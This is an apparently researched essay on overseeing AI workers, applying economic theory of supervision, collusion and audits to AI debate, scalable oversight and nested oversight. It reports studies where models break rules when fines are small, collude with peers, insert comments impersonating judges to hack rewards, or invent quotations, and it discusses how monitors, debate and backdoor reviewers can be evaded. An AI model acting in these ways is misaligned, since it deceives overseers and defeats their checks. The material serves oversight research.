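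A laboratory can also state a penalty in a worker's instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) gave twelve models the role of a purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. When the instructions only stated the requirement, ten of the models complied every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, equal to the saving, compliance fell from 100 to 34 percent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100 to 48 percent for Gemma 4. Five models still complied every time.

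The models that switched were following Becker's logic, since cheating left them better off on average. The small fine had become a price for breaking the rule, and the rule alone had worked better. Laboratories should therefore be careful about telling workers the penalties, unless those penalties are large enough to deter. The violations were at least easy to find, because the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning in 96 percent of more than 6,000 cases.

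Other experiments suggest that models don't respond to punishment as people do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a game in which four players decide how much of their 20 tokens to put into a shared pot. When human players could pay to punish one another, their contributions in the last round rose by about twelve tokens. Language models' contributions fell slightly. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) reviews a wider and more mixed set of results. In one simulated legal system, agents committed fewer crimes when they perceived punishment as more severe. In a marketplace of 18 agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than sanctions or a court, and the researchers concluded that preventing misconduct works better than punishing it.

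Retraining and replacement matter only to an AI that has something to preserve. An instance that will end with its task loses nothing when the laboratory replaces it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) suggests giving long-lived agents tenure, memory and a reputation so that they have something to lose. It also proposes measuring how much an agent's behavior changes with its contract instead of assuming that it will. A laboratory that gave agents long memories would have to accept risks that frequent resets avoid.

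The threat of retraining might deter a misaligned model that acts to preserve its present aims, and it would cover all of the model's copies. If a laboratory audits 1 percent of jobs and each audit has an 80 percent chance of detecting cheating, a single dishonest job has less than a 1 percent chance of exposure. If 500 copies each cheat once, the chance of catching at least one is 98 percent. But the threat also gives the model a reason to hide, and a fixed penalty deters less as the gain from cheating grows. If the gain is 1,000 and the penalty is 10, deterrence requires a 99 percent chance of detection even when every job is audited. Penalties would do little to deter a model that could gain control of the laboratory's computers, so safety would depend on detection and on limits to what the model can do.

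### Losing control through layers of managers

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, offered a reason firms can't grow forever. Each manager can direct only a few people, so a large firm needs several layers, and each layer carries out the intentions of the one above imperfectly. If each layer preserves 90 percent of what the one above intended, five layers preserve 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. Eventually the loss outweighs the benefit of growing.

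The number of layers depends on how many people each manager directs. With ten subordinates per manager, a firm of 100,000 workers needs five layers of managers. If managers were cheap, the firm could give each one fewer subordinates, so that each subordinate got more attention, but it would then need more layers. With two subordinates per manager it needs 17, and if each layer preserves 90 percent of the original intention, only 17 percent survives. Each of the 17 layers would have to preserve 97 percent to match five layers that preserve 90 percent. Loss of control therefore doesn't depend on managers' salaries, and adding managers can make it worse.

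An AI laboratory can avoid much of this loss by giving every worker and overseer the same written brief, rather than arranging overseers in a chain. Nobody then relies on a summary of a summary, and each overseer compares the work directly with the brief. The layers of supervision return if AI managers split a project into parts and write new instructions for each, because a mistake in those instructions affects everyone below.

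Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, showed that Williamson's limit depends on how supervision works. The height of the hierarchy may limit the firm's size if employees can tell when a supervisor is watching, but not if they can't. Employees who know the schedule work hard only during the checks, whereas unpredictable checks affect all of their work.

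This result doesn't require expensive supervisors either. Cheap overseers could watch all the time, but a worker might still learn which kinds of mistakes they overlook. If a laboratory audits only some jobs, it should choose at least part of the sample at random. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends this alongside audits triggered by suspicious behavior, because agents may learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. Calvo and Wellisz also explained why firms pay equally able employees more at higher levels. The AI equivalent would be to audit a coordinating agent more closely than the workers it directs, even when they are all copies of one model.

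### Work that the measure leaves out

Pay for performance can backfire when a job has several parts, because a bonus for the measured part draws effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, showed that a fixed wage can therefore be the right choice even when a firm has good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentive pay.

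Suppose a researcher divides one unit of effort between speed (t₁) and care (t₂), and the work is worth 2√(t₁t₂). An equal split makes the work worth 1. If a bonus for speed moves the split to 90–10, measured speed rises by 80 percent but the value of the work falls to 0.6, so the firm would do better without the bonus.

Wang and colleagues saw a similar distortion in AI training. One of their graders gave higher scores to answers with confident details, and models trained on its scores invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in response to 97 to 100 percent of test questions. Another grader gave higher scores to answers that showed signs of diligence. Models trained on its scores left 67 or 98 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the model, and typically explained how to look up the answer instead. Neither grader checked facts. Across the experiments,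 41 to 66 percent of the improvement in score had no matching improvement in quality.

The distortion comes from what the overseer can measure, so adding cheap overseers helps only if they measure different things, for example if one reruns the code while another checks the citations. A laboratory also has to keep workers from choosing how they are measured. *Guardrails Between Agents* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents settled a dispute by holding a performance tournament, and the winner had chosen metrics that favored itself.

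Omissions are a particular problem when overseers check only part of a report. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested five language models in games where they reported how much various factors mattered, and counted how often they gave a real cause a weight of zero. The models responded strongly when the researchers spelled out the incentives, and more weakly but in the same direction over repeated rounds. The paper recommends removing the reward for omissions rather than relying on models not to notice it. In a research pipeline, this means auditing the failed runs a worker left out as well as the successful runs it reported.

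### Collusion between supervisor and worker

The analysis so far assumes an honest supervisor. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) analyses a firm in which a supervisor who finds evidence about a worker can agree with the worker to hide it. Such coalitions can greatly reduce both supervisory effort and communication within the firm. In the earlier example with a penalty of 10, a dishonest worker who is reported loses 20, the penalty plus the gain of 10. The worker would therefore pay the supervisor up to 20 for silence, and the firm must offer at least that much for each report. With a penalty of 100, it must offer at least 110. Heavier penalties thus make bribes more tempting, which is another reason to prefer frequent audits with small penalties if audits are cheap.

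The cost of supervision matters more when a worker bribes the supervisor before the audit. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to include workers who pay a supervisor not to look for evidence. It shows that the firm can ignore this kind of collusion if supervision is likely to produce information at low cost. Cheap supervision doesn't remove the other kind, in which a supervisor finds evidence and then hides it.

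Firms can appoint supervisors to watch the supervisors. In *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, Strulovici (2021) assumed that the supervisors in such a chain have no ethical motives and that any two neighbors can bargain to avoid a punishment that would leave them jointly worse off. He proved that monitoring is then impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited. Adding cheaper layers of supervisors doesn't remove this problem, so a laboratory has to prevent the bargaining or use at least some supervisors that are honest for reasons other than reward.

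AI overseers don't need money to collude. Two copies of a model might share an aim, or they might approve each other's work in return for approval later. Training could encourage this by rewarding both whenever a result passes. To guard against collusion, the laboratory can reward overseers only for accuracy, block private messages and assign overseers at random. It can also use different models, although *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a difference in size isn't enough to prevent collusion. In a simulated market where two language models set prices, the larger one could anchor a high price and the smaller one followed.

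Replacing one colluding agent may not end the collusion. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) studied agents that were supposed to accept a peer's claim only after seeing its complete raw log, which was too large for their communication channel. Collusion continued after the rewards for it stopped, and after the researchers replaced one partner with a new agent that had no memory of earlier episodes. In such a case, a laboratory would also need to retrain or reset the remaining agent.

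### Keeping overseers attentive

An overseer can also fail through neglect, because an auditor that bears the cost of each audit has little reason to look if workers rarely cheat. Suppose each audit costs the auditor m, each catch earns it R, every audit of dishonest work succeeds, and there are no false alarms. Auditing is then worthwhile only if the share of dishonest jobs is above m/R. Below that share, auditors stop checking and workers start cheating again, so in equilibrium the share is exactly m/R. Raising the penalty on workers reduces the number of audits but not the amount of cheating.

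In this model, cheaper audits reduce dishonest work. If catching a dishonest job earns the auditor 10, cutting the cost of an audit from 1 to 0.1 lowers the share of dishonest jobs from 10 to 1 percent. Agarwal and colleagues caution that learning agents may not settle at this equilibrium, and cite experiments in which people responded to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. They propose adjusting the rewards for worker and auditor as both learn.

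One experiment tested adjusting rewards during training, using two copies of a small coding model. One copy wrote programs and the other wrote tests meant to expose bugs, and either could decline. After each of 80 rounds, an algorithm chose the next set of rewards from eight candidates. The share of tasks with wrong programs fell from 62 to 29 percent, while with fixed rewards it stayed at about 60 percent. Some of the drop came from declining more tasks. On a separate benchmark, the adaptive method produced fewer wrong programs than a simple fixed reward but also solved fewer problems. The main comparison used one training run per method, so it's only an early sign that adjusting rewards works.

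A laboratory can avoid part of this problem by using software to commit to an audit rate. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026) recommends Stackelberg security games, models in which a defender commits to an inspection schedule and an attacker responds. Software can guarantee that an overseer receives every job, but not that the overseer reads it carefully, so the detection probability d still depends on the overseer.

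*But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) proposes a contract that makes the monitor responsible for monitoring, even when its observations are private and take effort. The employer occasionally arranges a violation in secret and rewards the monitor for reporting it. Because the employer knows about the violation, a failure to report it is a sign of neglect. For example, a monitor might detect 80 percent of violations by reading carefully and earn 50 units of pay for each catch. If the effort of reading each job carefully is worth 1 unit to the monitor, planting violations in 2.5 percent of jobs is enough to make it worthwhile.

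Planted violations work whether supervisors are cheap or expensive, but they suit AI particularly well. A human firm may need someone to do bad work on purpose, whereas a laboratory can insert a prepared violation into a copy of an AI worker's log and have an overseer examine it, without harming the real project. The results also provide an estimate of d, the detection rate. If an overseer finds 320 of 400 planted violations, the estimate is 80 percent, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. At that rate, with a gain of 10 and a penalty of 1, auditing everything won't deter cheating.

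The estimate is reliable only if planted violations resemble real ones and the overseer can't tell which are planted. The laboratory can also plant only the kinds of violation it has thought of, and a dishonest worker may commit others. Agarwal and colleagues suggest also having a judge review every answer the auditor flags and a hidden random sample of the rest. This can reveal unexpected violations, but slowly if they are rare. Suppose one answer in a thousand is dishonest, the auditor catches 80 percent of those, and the judge reviews 5 percent of the answers the auditor passes. Random review will then expose about one missed violation per 100,000 answers, and a human judge would have to read about 5,000 answers to find it.

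## Debate between AI copies and the cost of judging it

A person who reviews answers at random spends most of their time reading sound ones. Debate uses a second AI to find the doubtful part first, so the judge only has to look there. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two agents, usually copies of one model, answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.

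In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a vacation in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, not a full comparison of the two places. This works if, as the paper puts it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat that as an empirical claim, which may hold for some questions and not for others.

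Debate also makes collusion less attractive because one agent's gain is the other's loss. Unlike the neighbors in Strulovici's chains of monitors, the debaters can't make a deal that raises both their scores. But two copies that share an aim outside the game could still agree to let a mistake pass. They might also overlook the same mistake, in which case the judge would have no dispute to settle.

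### A million steps and one judgement

Suppose Alice has added up 1,048,576 invoices (2²⁰) and Bob disputes the total. The judge has time to check only one addition. Irving and colleagues describe a halving method that makes this enough:

1. Alice states the running total after half of the invoices.
2. Bob compares it with its own running total. If they match, the mistake is in the second half. If they don't, it is in the first half.
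3. The debaters repeat this with the disputed half, which shrinks to 262,144 invoices, then 131,072, and so on.
4. After 20 rounds, one invoice remains. The debaters agree on the total before it and disagree on the total after it. The judge reads that invoice, does one addition and names the winner.

Alice can't hide a wrong total by giving a correct subtotal at the halfway point, because the dispute then moves to the second half. If her total is right, the last addition will be right too, and Bob loses.

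Alice's sum is the object-level work and takes about a million steps. Bob needs another million to repeat it. If both saved their running totals, they only have to look them up during the debate, and the oversight overhead is about 1. If they saved nothing, each has to recompute half a million steps, then a quarter of a million, and so on, which adds about a million steps each and raises the overhead to about 3. An overseer that reran the sum without a debate would also have an overhead of 1, but the judge would have to trust its verdict, whereas in a debate the judge doesn't have to trust either copy. A judge who instead checked one invoice at random would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a single mistake.

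Twenty rounds in sequence also take time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version with a single exchange, for computations built from simple logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs. For a computation with s gates, that is at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates. The method can't be improved much, because any question that depends on all n bits of its input requires the judge to read at least log₂(n) bits. Bits measure only how much the judge reads, though, and in a debate about research one bit might stand for a judgement that takes an expert all afternoon.

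### What an honest debater has to spend

Bob could win the invoice debate because repeating the sum took little computation. The 2018 paper's main theorem covers much harder problems. It shows that a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the solution takes an astronomical number of steps. But the theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and a real model might have the right answer without enough computing power to defend it.

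Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit what the honest side has to spend. They consider a task with T steps, some of which call for human judgement, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. Alice writes out the whole record, Bob points to a supposed mistake, and the judge checks that step. They prove three bounds, where l is the length of one question put to a person:

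- The honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T.
- The judge's work grows in proportion to l log T.
- The number of human judgements is constant, however long the task is.

The bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The proof uses cross-examination, in which the judge or the opposing debater questions a fresh copy of a debater. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone, so it can't tailor its answers to it. Unlike a human witness, an AI can easily be copied for this purpose.

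People often disagree, so a second theorem treats each judgement as a probability. In the paper's example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and excludes one for a methodological flaw. Alice predicts that three quarters of people would see the flaw. If Bob objects, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

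The number of human judgements now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to those judgements. If every judgement's probability shifts by at most 1 percentage point, the final answer's probability shifts by at most K points. The number of judgements still doesn't grow with T, the number of steps in the task. For a million-step task, the savings disappear when K reaches about 1,000, the square root of T.

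Even a constant number of opinions can be large. With K equal to 1, the judge in the published protocol measures the share of raters to within 1/600, using about 20 million opinions on a single question. A practical version would have to accept a much rougher estimate. A poll of 100 raters, for example, would usually come within 9 percentage points of the true share. The theorem therefore shows how the judging workload grows, but is little help in estimating the workload for any particular debate.

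It also makes demanding assumptions. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and those judgements must be a sound guide to the truth. The most restrictive requirement is that Alice produce a complete argument that a patient person could in principle check from beginning to end. A model may know something from experience without being able to write out such an argument at a practical length.

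### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters could avoid writing out a whole argument by expanding only the disputed part, as the halving method does. But Bob then has to know which part to dispute. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that dishonest human debaters arguing about physics problems could often exploit this by building a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

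Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number known to have factors that nobody in the example can find. The honest debater cites a test showing that the number isn't prime. The dishonest one says that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about where the factors are, and splitting each range again doesn't help.

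Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater could probably expose this trick, because the judge can understand why factoring is hard. The misleading physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is true if its answer is right but has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then assumes the sub-claim and repeats the process with another. After enough repetitions, the argument either is correct or contains false claims that the debater can use to support almost anything. The debater never checks which claims are false, so questioning the debater doesn't reveal them.

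If one step in a million is wrong and nobody knows which, the halving method is no better than picking a step at random. An honest argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because nearly every step checked will be correct in both. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when random checking would find the flaw, either because the argument is small relative to the available compute or because it fails only if many steps are wrong. If there is enough compute to check every step, both debaters could write out their whole arguments for an AI checker to read.

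### Estimating where a flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give Bob an easier job. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, only to estimate how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the question and splits the argument into q sub-claims.
2. Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim to examine, and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
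4. They split that sub-claim in the same way, and continue for d rounds until a person can judge what is left. Alice earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors.

Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither side knows which. Bob gives each a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice can only guess, so it will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for that one is off by 10 percentage points. If Alice hides the flaw again in the next round, Bob's estimate will be off by only about 1 point. Alice gets very little reward, so hiding a flaw from both sides no longer wins the debate.

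The protocol needs two extra assumptions to reward a correct argument. Alice must be able to answer every sub-claim in the argument, and the argument must be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts don't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each sub-claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with a probability of at most ρε. If two thirds of studies favor a drug, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do. For a chain of ten claims that must all be true, ρ is 10, because ten separate 1 percent risks can add up to 10 percent. Bob can defeat such a chain by casting a little doubt on each claim, even if the chain is sound, so the protocol protects against false arguments but also rejects some true ones.

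Stability also determines how many debates it takes to get a useful training signal. If Bob picks sub-claims at random, it takes about qᵈ debates, which is a million for ten sub-claims and six rounds. With the new protocol it takes about ρᵈ, which is roughly 4,000 if ρ is 4 but still a million for the ten-link chain.

Running fewer debates may not reduce total compute, because Bob's estimates can require a lot of it. The theorem's upper limit on Bob's work includes the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims per round. This factor is about 1,500 for three sub-claims and 10 billion for ten. Alice should therefore use few sub-claims per round, but the savings in debates require q to be well above ρ. An estimator that needs less compute than the limit may exist. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training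 will find one. A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

### Experiments with human judges

The first test of debate used an AI judge that could see only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two agents chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four. Results with written arguments were less consistent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer questions about long texts. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate did better when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

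Most of these experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer, whether or not it is true. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both on 121 factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views and half with skeptical ones, and ran 448 sessions of each kind with GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Judges could ask questions during the three rounds. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. When a consultant argued against a judge's correct answer, the judge abandoned that answer about half the time.

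Sessions lasted about 11 minutes, so a gain of 6.9 percentage points means roughly 2 hours and 40 minutes of human time per additional correct verdict. That could be worthwhile for a decision about whether to deploy a model, but not for routine checks of a worker's code.

Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and 507 human participants across five experiments. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about them. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and each participant judged one debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy, a drop small enough to be chance. Debate corrected some mistakes, but judges were choosing between two statements, so 57.6 percent is only a little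 better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The same data suggest two ways to get more from human judges. Combining several people's verdicts, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other added nothing. Individual verdicts with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, though they covered only 28 percent of cases. A laboratory could accept those and spend more effort on the rest.

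### Experiments with AI judges

AI judges cost much less than people, but debate helps them less reliably. Carro and colleagues also showed debates to AI models weaker than the debaters. The table gives these judges' accuracy when the researchers hadn't planted any beliefs in them.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
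| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant, and they went in opposite directions. Rahman and colleagues had a more encouraging result on their COVID-19 claims. AI judges told to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 percent, compared with 69.8 percent for judges without such instructions.

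*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for the mixed results. One model attempted a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. The gains came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions.

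In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's view. When gpt-oss-20B judged without a critic, it did its own checking in 67 to 82 percent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic's help, it became less careful, and that share fell to between 16 and 31 percent. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis.

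Those experiments measured single verdicts, but in training a model has thousands of chances to learn what its judge gets wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the baseline, where the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

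In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent for the baseline and 77.3 percent for training with the true answers, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak. Without an answer key, a laboratory wouldn't know when to stop the baseline run, so a method that doesn't deteriorate has a larger advantage than the 2-point difference in peak accuracy. Debate also made training less efficient, because only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems and the researchers had to reduce the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. However, a laboratory only has to train the model once, and every copy benefits.

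### When more debater compute helps

The first critique seems to be the best use of extra compute. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals from successful debates, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases. In a preliminary check on programming problems, replacing the critic with a second advocate used about as much compute but didn't work as well. If a critique uses as much compute as the solution, the overhead is about 100 percent of the solution's compute, plus whatever the judge uses. A longer debate mainly adds to this overhead.

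More rounds can help a judge that is too weak to work through the problem itself. Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Letting the solver answer the critic then raised the judge's accuracy almost to the level the normal judge had reached with one critique. The extra round did not help the normal judge. More debater compute may therefore substitute for a better judge, at least up to a point.

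Using compute to train a critic to win is riskier. In early runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle mistakes. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the problem. When they instead rewarded a critic for convincing the judge of the true verdict, it learned slowly, even though a similar critic could learn to recognise correct solutions. They think debate training leads to exploiting the judge by default unless developers restrict the players. They also describe a separate 2026 experiment in which the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

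Adding AI judges doesn't solve this problem if they share the same weaknesses. Carro and colleagues found no significant improvement when they expanded panels from three AI judges to seven. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small models as judges, the best panel of three scored 89.61 percent, while the best single judge scored 89.55 percent with a third of the compute. Judges who discussed their answers always did worse as a group than their best member did alone. Mixed panels are more promising. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion raised the accuracy of seven different AI judges from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but didn't help seven copies of one model.

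Before adding more debate, a laboratory can use tasks with known answers to measure whether the critic beats the unaided judge, whether the judge still does its own checking, and whether another round improves any verdicts. If debaters win more often as they train but the judge's accuracy stays flat, the extra compute is only making them more persuasive. Fuzzy research tasks have no answer key, so the laboratory would have to assume that results from mathematics and code carry over to them.

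## Experiments with stronger and more numerous overseers

A laboratory with spare compute can run a stronger overseer, or more overseers of the same strength. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) varied the overseer's capability. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) kept capability fixed and ran one to ten overseers on the same code.

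### Games against a stronger opponent

Engels and colleagues treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an attacker that tries to get past it. They rate the players with Elo scores, which come from chess. If the attacker's score is D points higher than the overseer's, the overseer wins with probability

1/(1 + 10^(D/400))

Equal players each win half the time. An overseer that trails by 200 points wins 24 percent of games, and one that trails by 400 wins 9 percent.

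Each model has a general score, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. It also has two scores for each game, one as overseer and one as attacker. Engels and colleagues expected a game score to depend on the general score g in three stages. Below some level g₁, a model can't play at all, like a toddler at chess. Above a higher level g₂ there is nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe, where perfect players always draw. Between these two plateaus the game score rises in a straight line:

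game score = E₁ + b(g − g₁)

where E₁ is the score on the lower plateau and b is the number of game points gained per general point.

They tested this curve on a version of Nim. Players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who leaves the count at 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and the programs' scores roughly followed the curve, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy. On a task with such a plateau, a laboratory gains nothing by strengthening an overseer that has already reached it.

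Four other games are closer to real oversight. The last column of the table shows an overseer's estimated success rate against an attacker with a general score 400 points higher. In these estimates, the overseer can work up to that attacker through models of intermediate strength whenever this helps.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gains more from general capability | Estimated success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
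| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer among them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots hidden malicious behavior in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor keeps an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7 percent, but that is barely above the 50 percent a judge would get by guessing. In the other games, an overseer acting at random would almost never win.

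These rates are predictions from lines fitted to the results, and some extend well beyond the games played. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers barely exceeded a 50 percent success rate against the weakest overseers. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those from weaker attackers. The attacker's advantage may therefore stop growing once nearly all its backdoors work, which would make the 10 percent estimate too pessimistic.

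In Debate and Wargames, greater capability improved overseers' performance but barely helped attackers. A laboratory can take advantage of this by choosing forms of oversight in which extra capability mostly helps the overseer.

### Nested oversight

In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on up to the target model. Every level has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each level. More levels make each step easier but add opportunities to fail.

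Suppose an overseer has a 600-point advantage in a game against an attacker of equal general capability. The target model is 800 general points above the first trusted model, and each general point adds one game point for both roles. With a single level, the trusted model oversees the target directly and trails by 200 game points. With four levels, each overseer faces an attacker only 200 general points above it and leads by 400 game points.

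| Levels | Success at each level | Success overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 91% | 68% |
| 8 | 95% | 65% |

Four levels are best here. For games that strongly favor the overseer, Engels and colleagues prove that the optimal number of levels approaches the general gap times ln(10)/400, or about one level for every 174 points. If the attacker has the advantage at equal capability, one level appears to be best, because each extra level adds another game that the overseer will probably lose. For Backdoor Code, they found a middle range of gaps where two levels are best.

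Multiplying the chances assumes that the levels are independent. A weakness common to all the models could defeat several levels at once, and the study didn't test this by running a complete chain. A laboratory would also have to repeat the process for new generations of models. Even if a chain works 99 percent of the time, it has about a 50 percent chance of failing at least once in 69 uses.

### Turning more compute into more capability

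The results so far cover the capability of overseers but not the number of copies. Every Mafia game had five villagers, and Engels and colleagues did not test whether ten would do better. Applying their curves to a laboratory with spare chips would require knowing how many points an overseer gains each time its compute doubles. If it gained 50 points per doubling, closing a 400-point gap would take eight doublings, or 256 times as much compute.

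There is probably no single rate at which more overseers can substitute for stronger ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that a model's measured performance depends on how much compute it gets while working and how it uses that compute. An overseer can use compute to reason for longer, run tests, or judge the same work several times and take a vote.

Voting has the clearest limits. *IF-RewardBench* (2026), a test of AI judges, measured how closely a judge's ranking of answers matched the correct one, with 1 meaning a perfect match. On one task, the model GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 with a single judgement, 0.460 with a majority of three, and 0.484 with a majority of five or seven. With nine, the score fell to 0.480. Turning off the model's reasoning lowered the single-judgement score to 0.284, so reasoning raised the score more than twice as much as four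 extra votes did.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) separates random error from bias in a model's repeated judgements. Random error shrinks as the model makes more judgements, but bias remains however much compute the laboratory adds, because the model keeps making the same mistake.

A better judge can remove mistakes that repetition leaves in place. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports an experiment in which a judge trained to check mathematical reasoning raised a Llama model's accuracy from 77 to 87 percent, while a general-purpose judge raised it by only 1 percentage point. Both judges have about 7 billion parameters, so the difference came from training rather than size.

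### Holding sabotage to a target rate

Overman and Bayati ask a more practical question: given a group of imperfect overseers, how cautious should the system be? Their method adjusts its caution as it goes, aiming for a chosen rate of harmful actions, α:

1. The worker proposes several actions, each with a score U for how useful it seems. One is a cautious fallback, such as deferring, which the method assumes is harmless.
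2. Every overseer scores every action. An action's penalty P is the sum, over all overseers, of how far its score differs from the fallback's.
3. The system chooses the action with the highest U − λP. When λ (lambda) is zero, the overseers have no influence. When it is large enough, the fallback always wins. (This λ has nothing to do with the exponent for research progress.)
4. After learning whether the chosen action was harmful, the system adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here ℓ is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one, and η sets the size of the steps.

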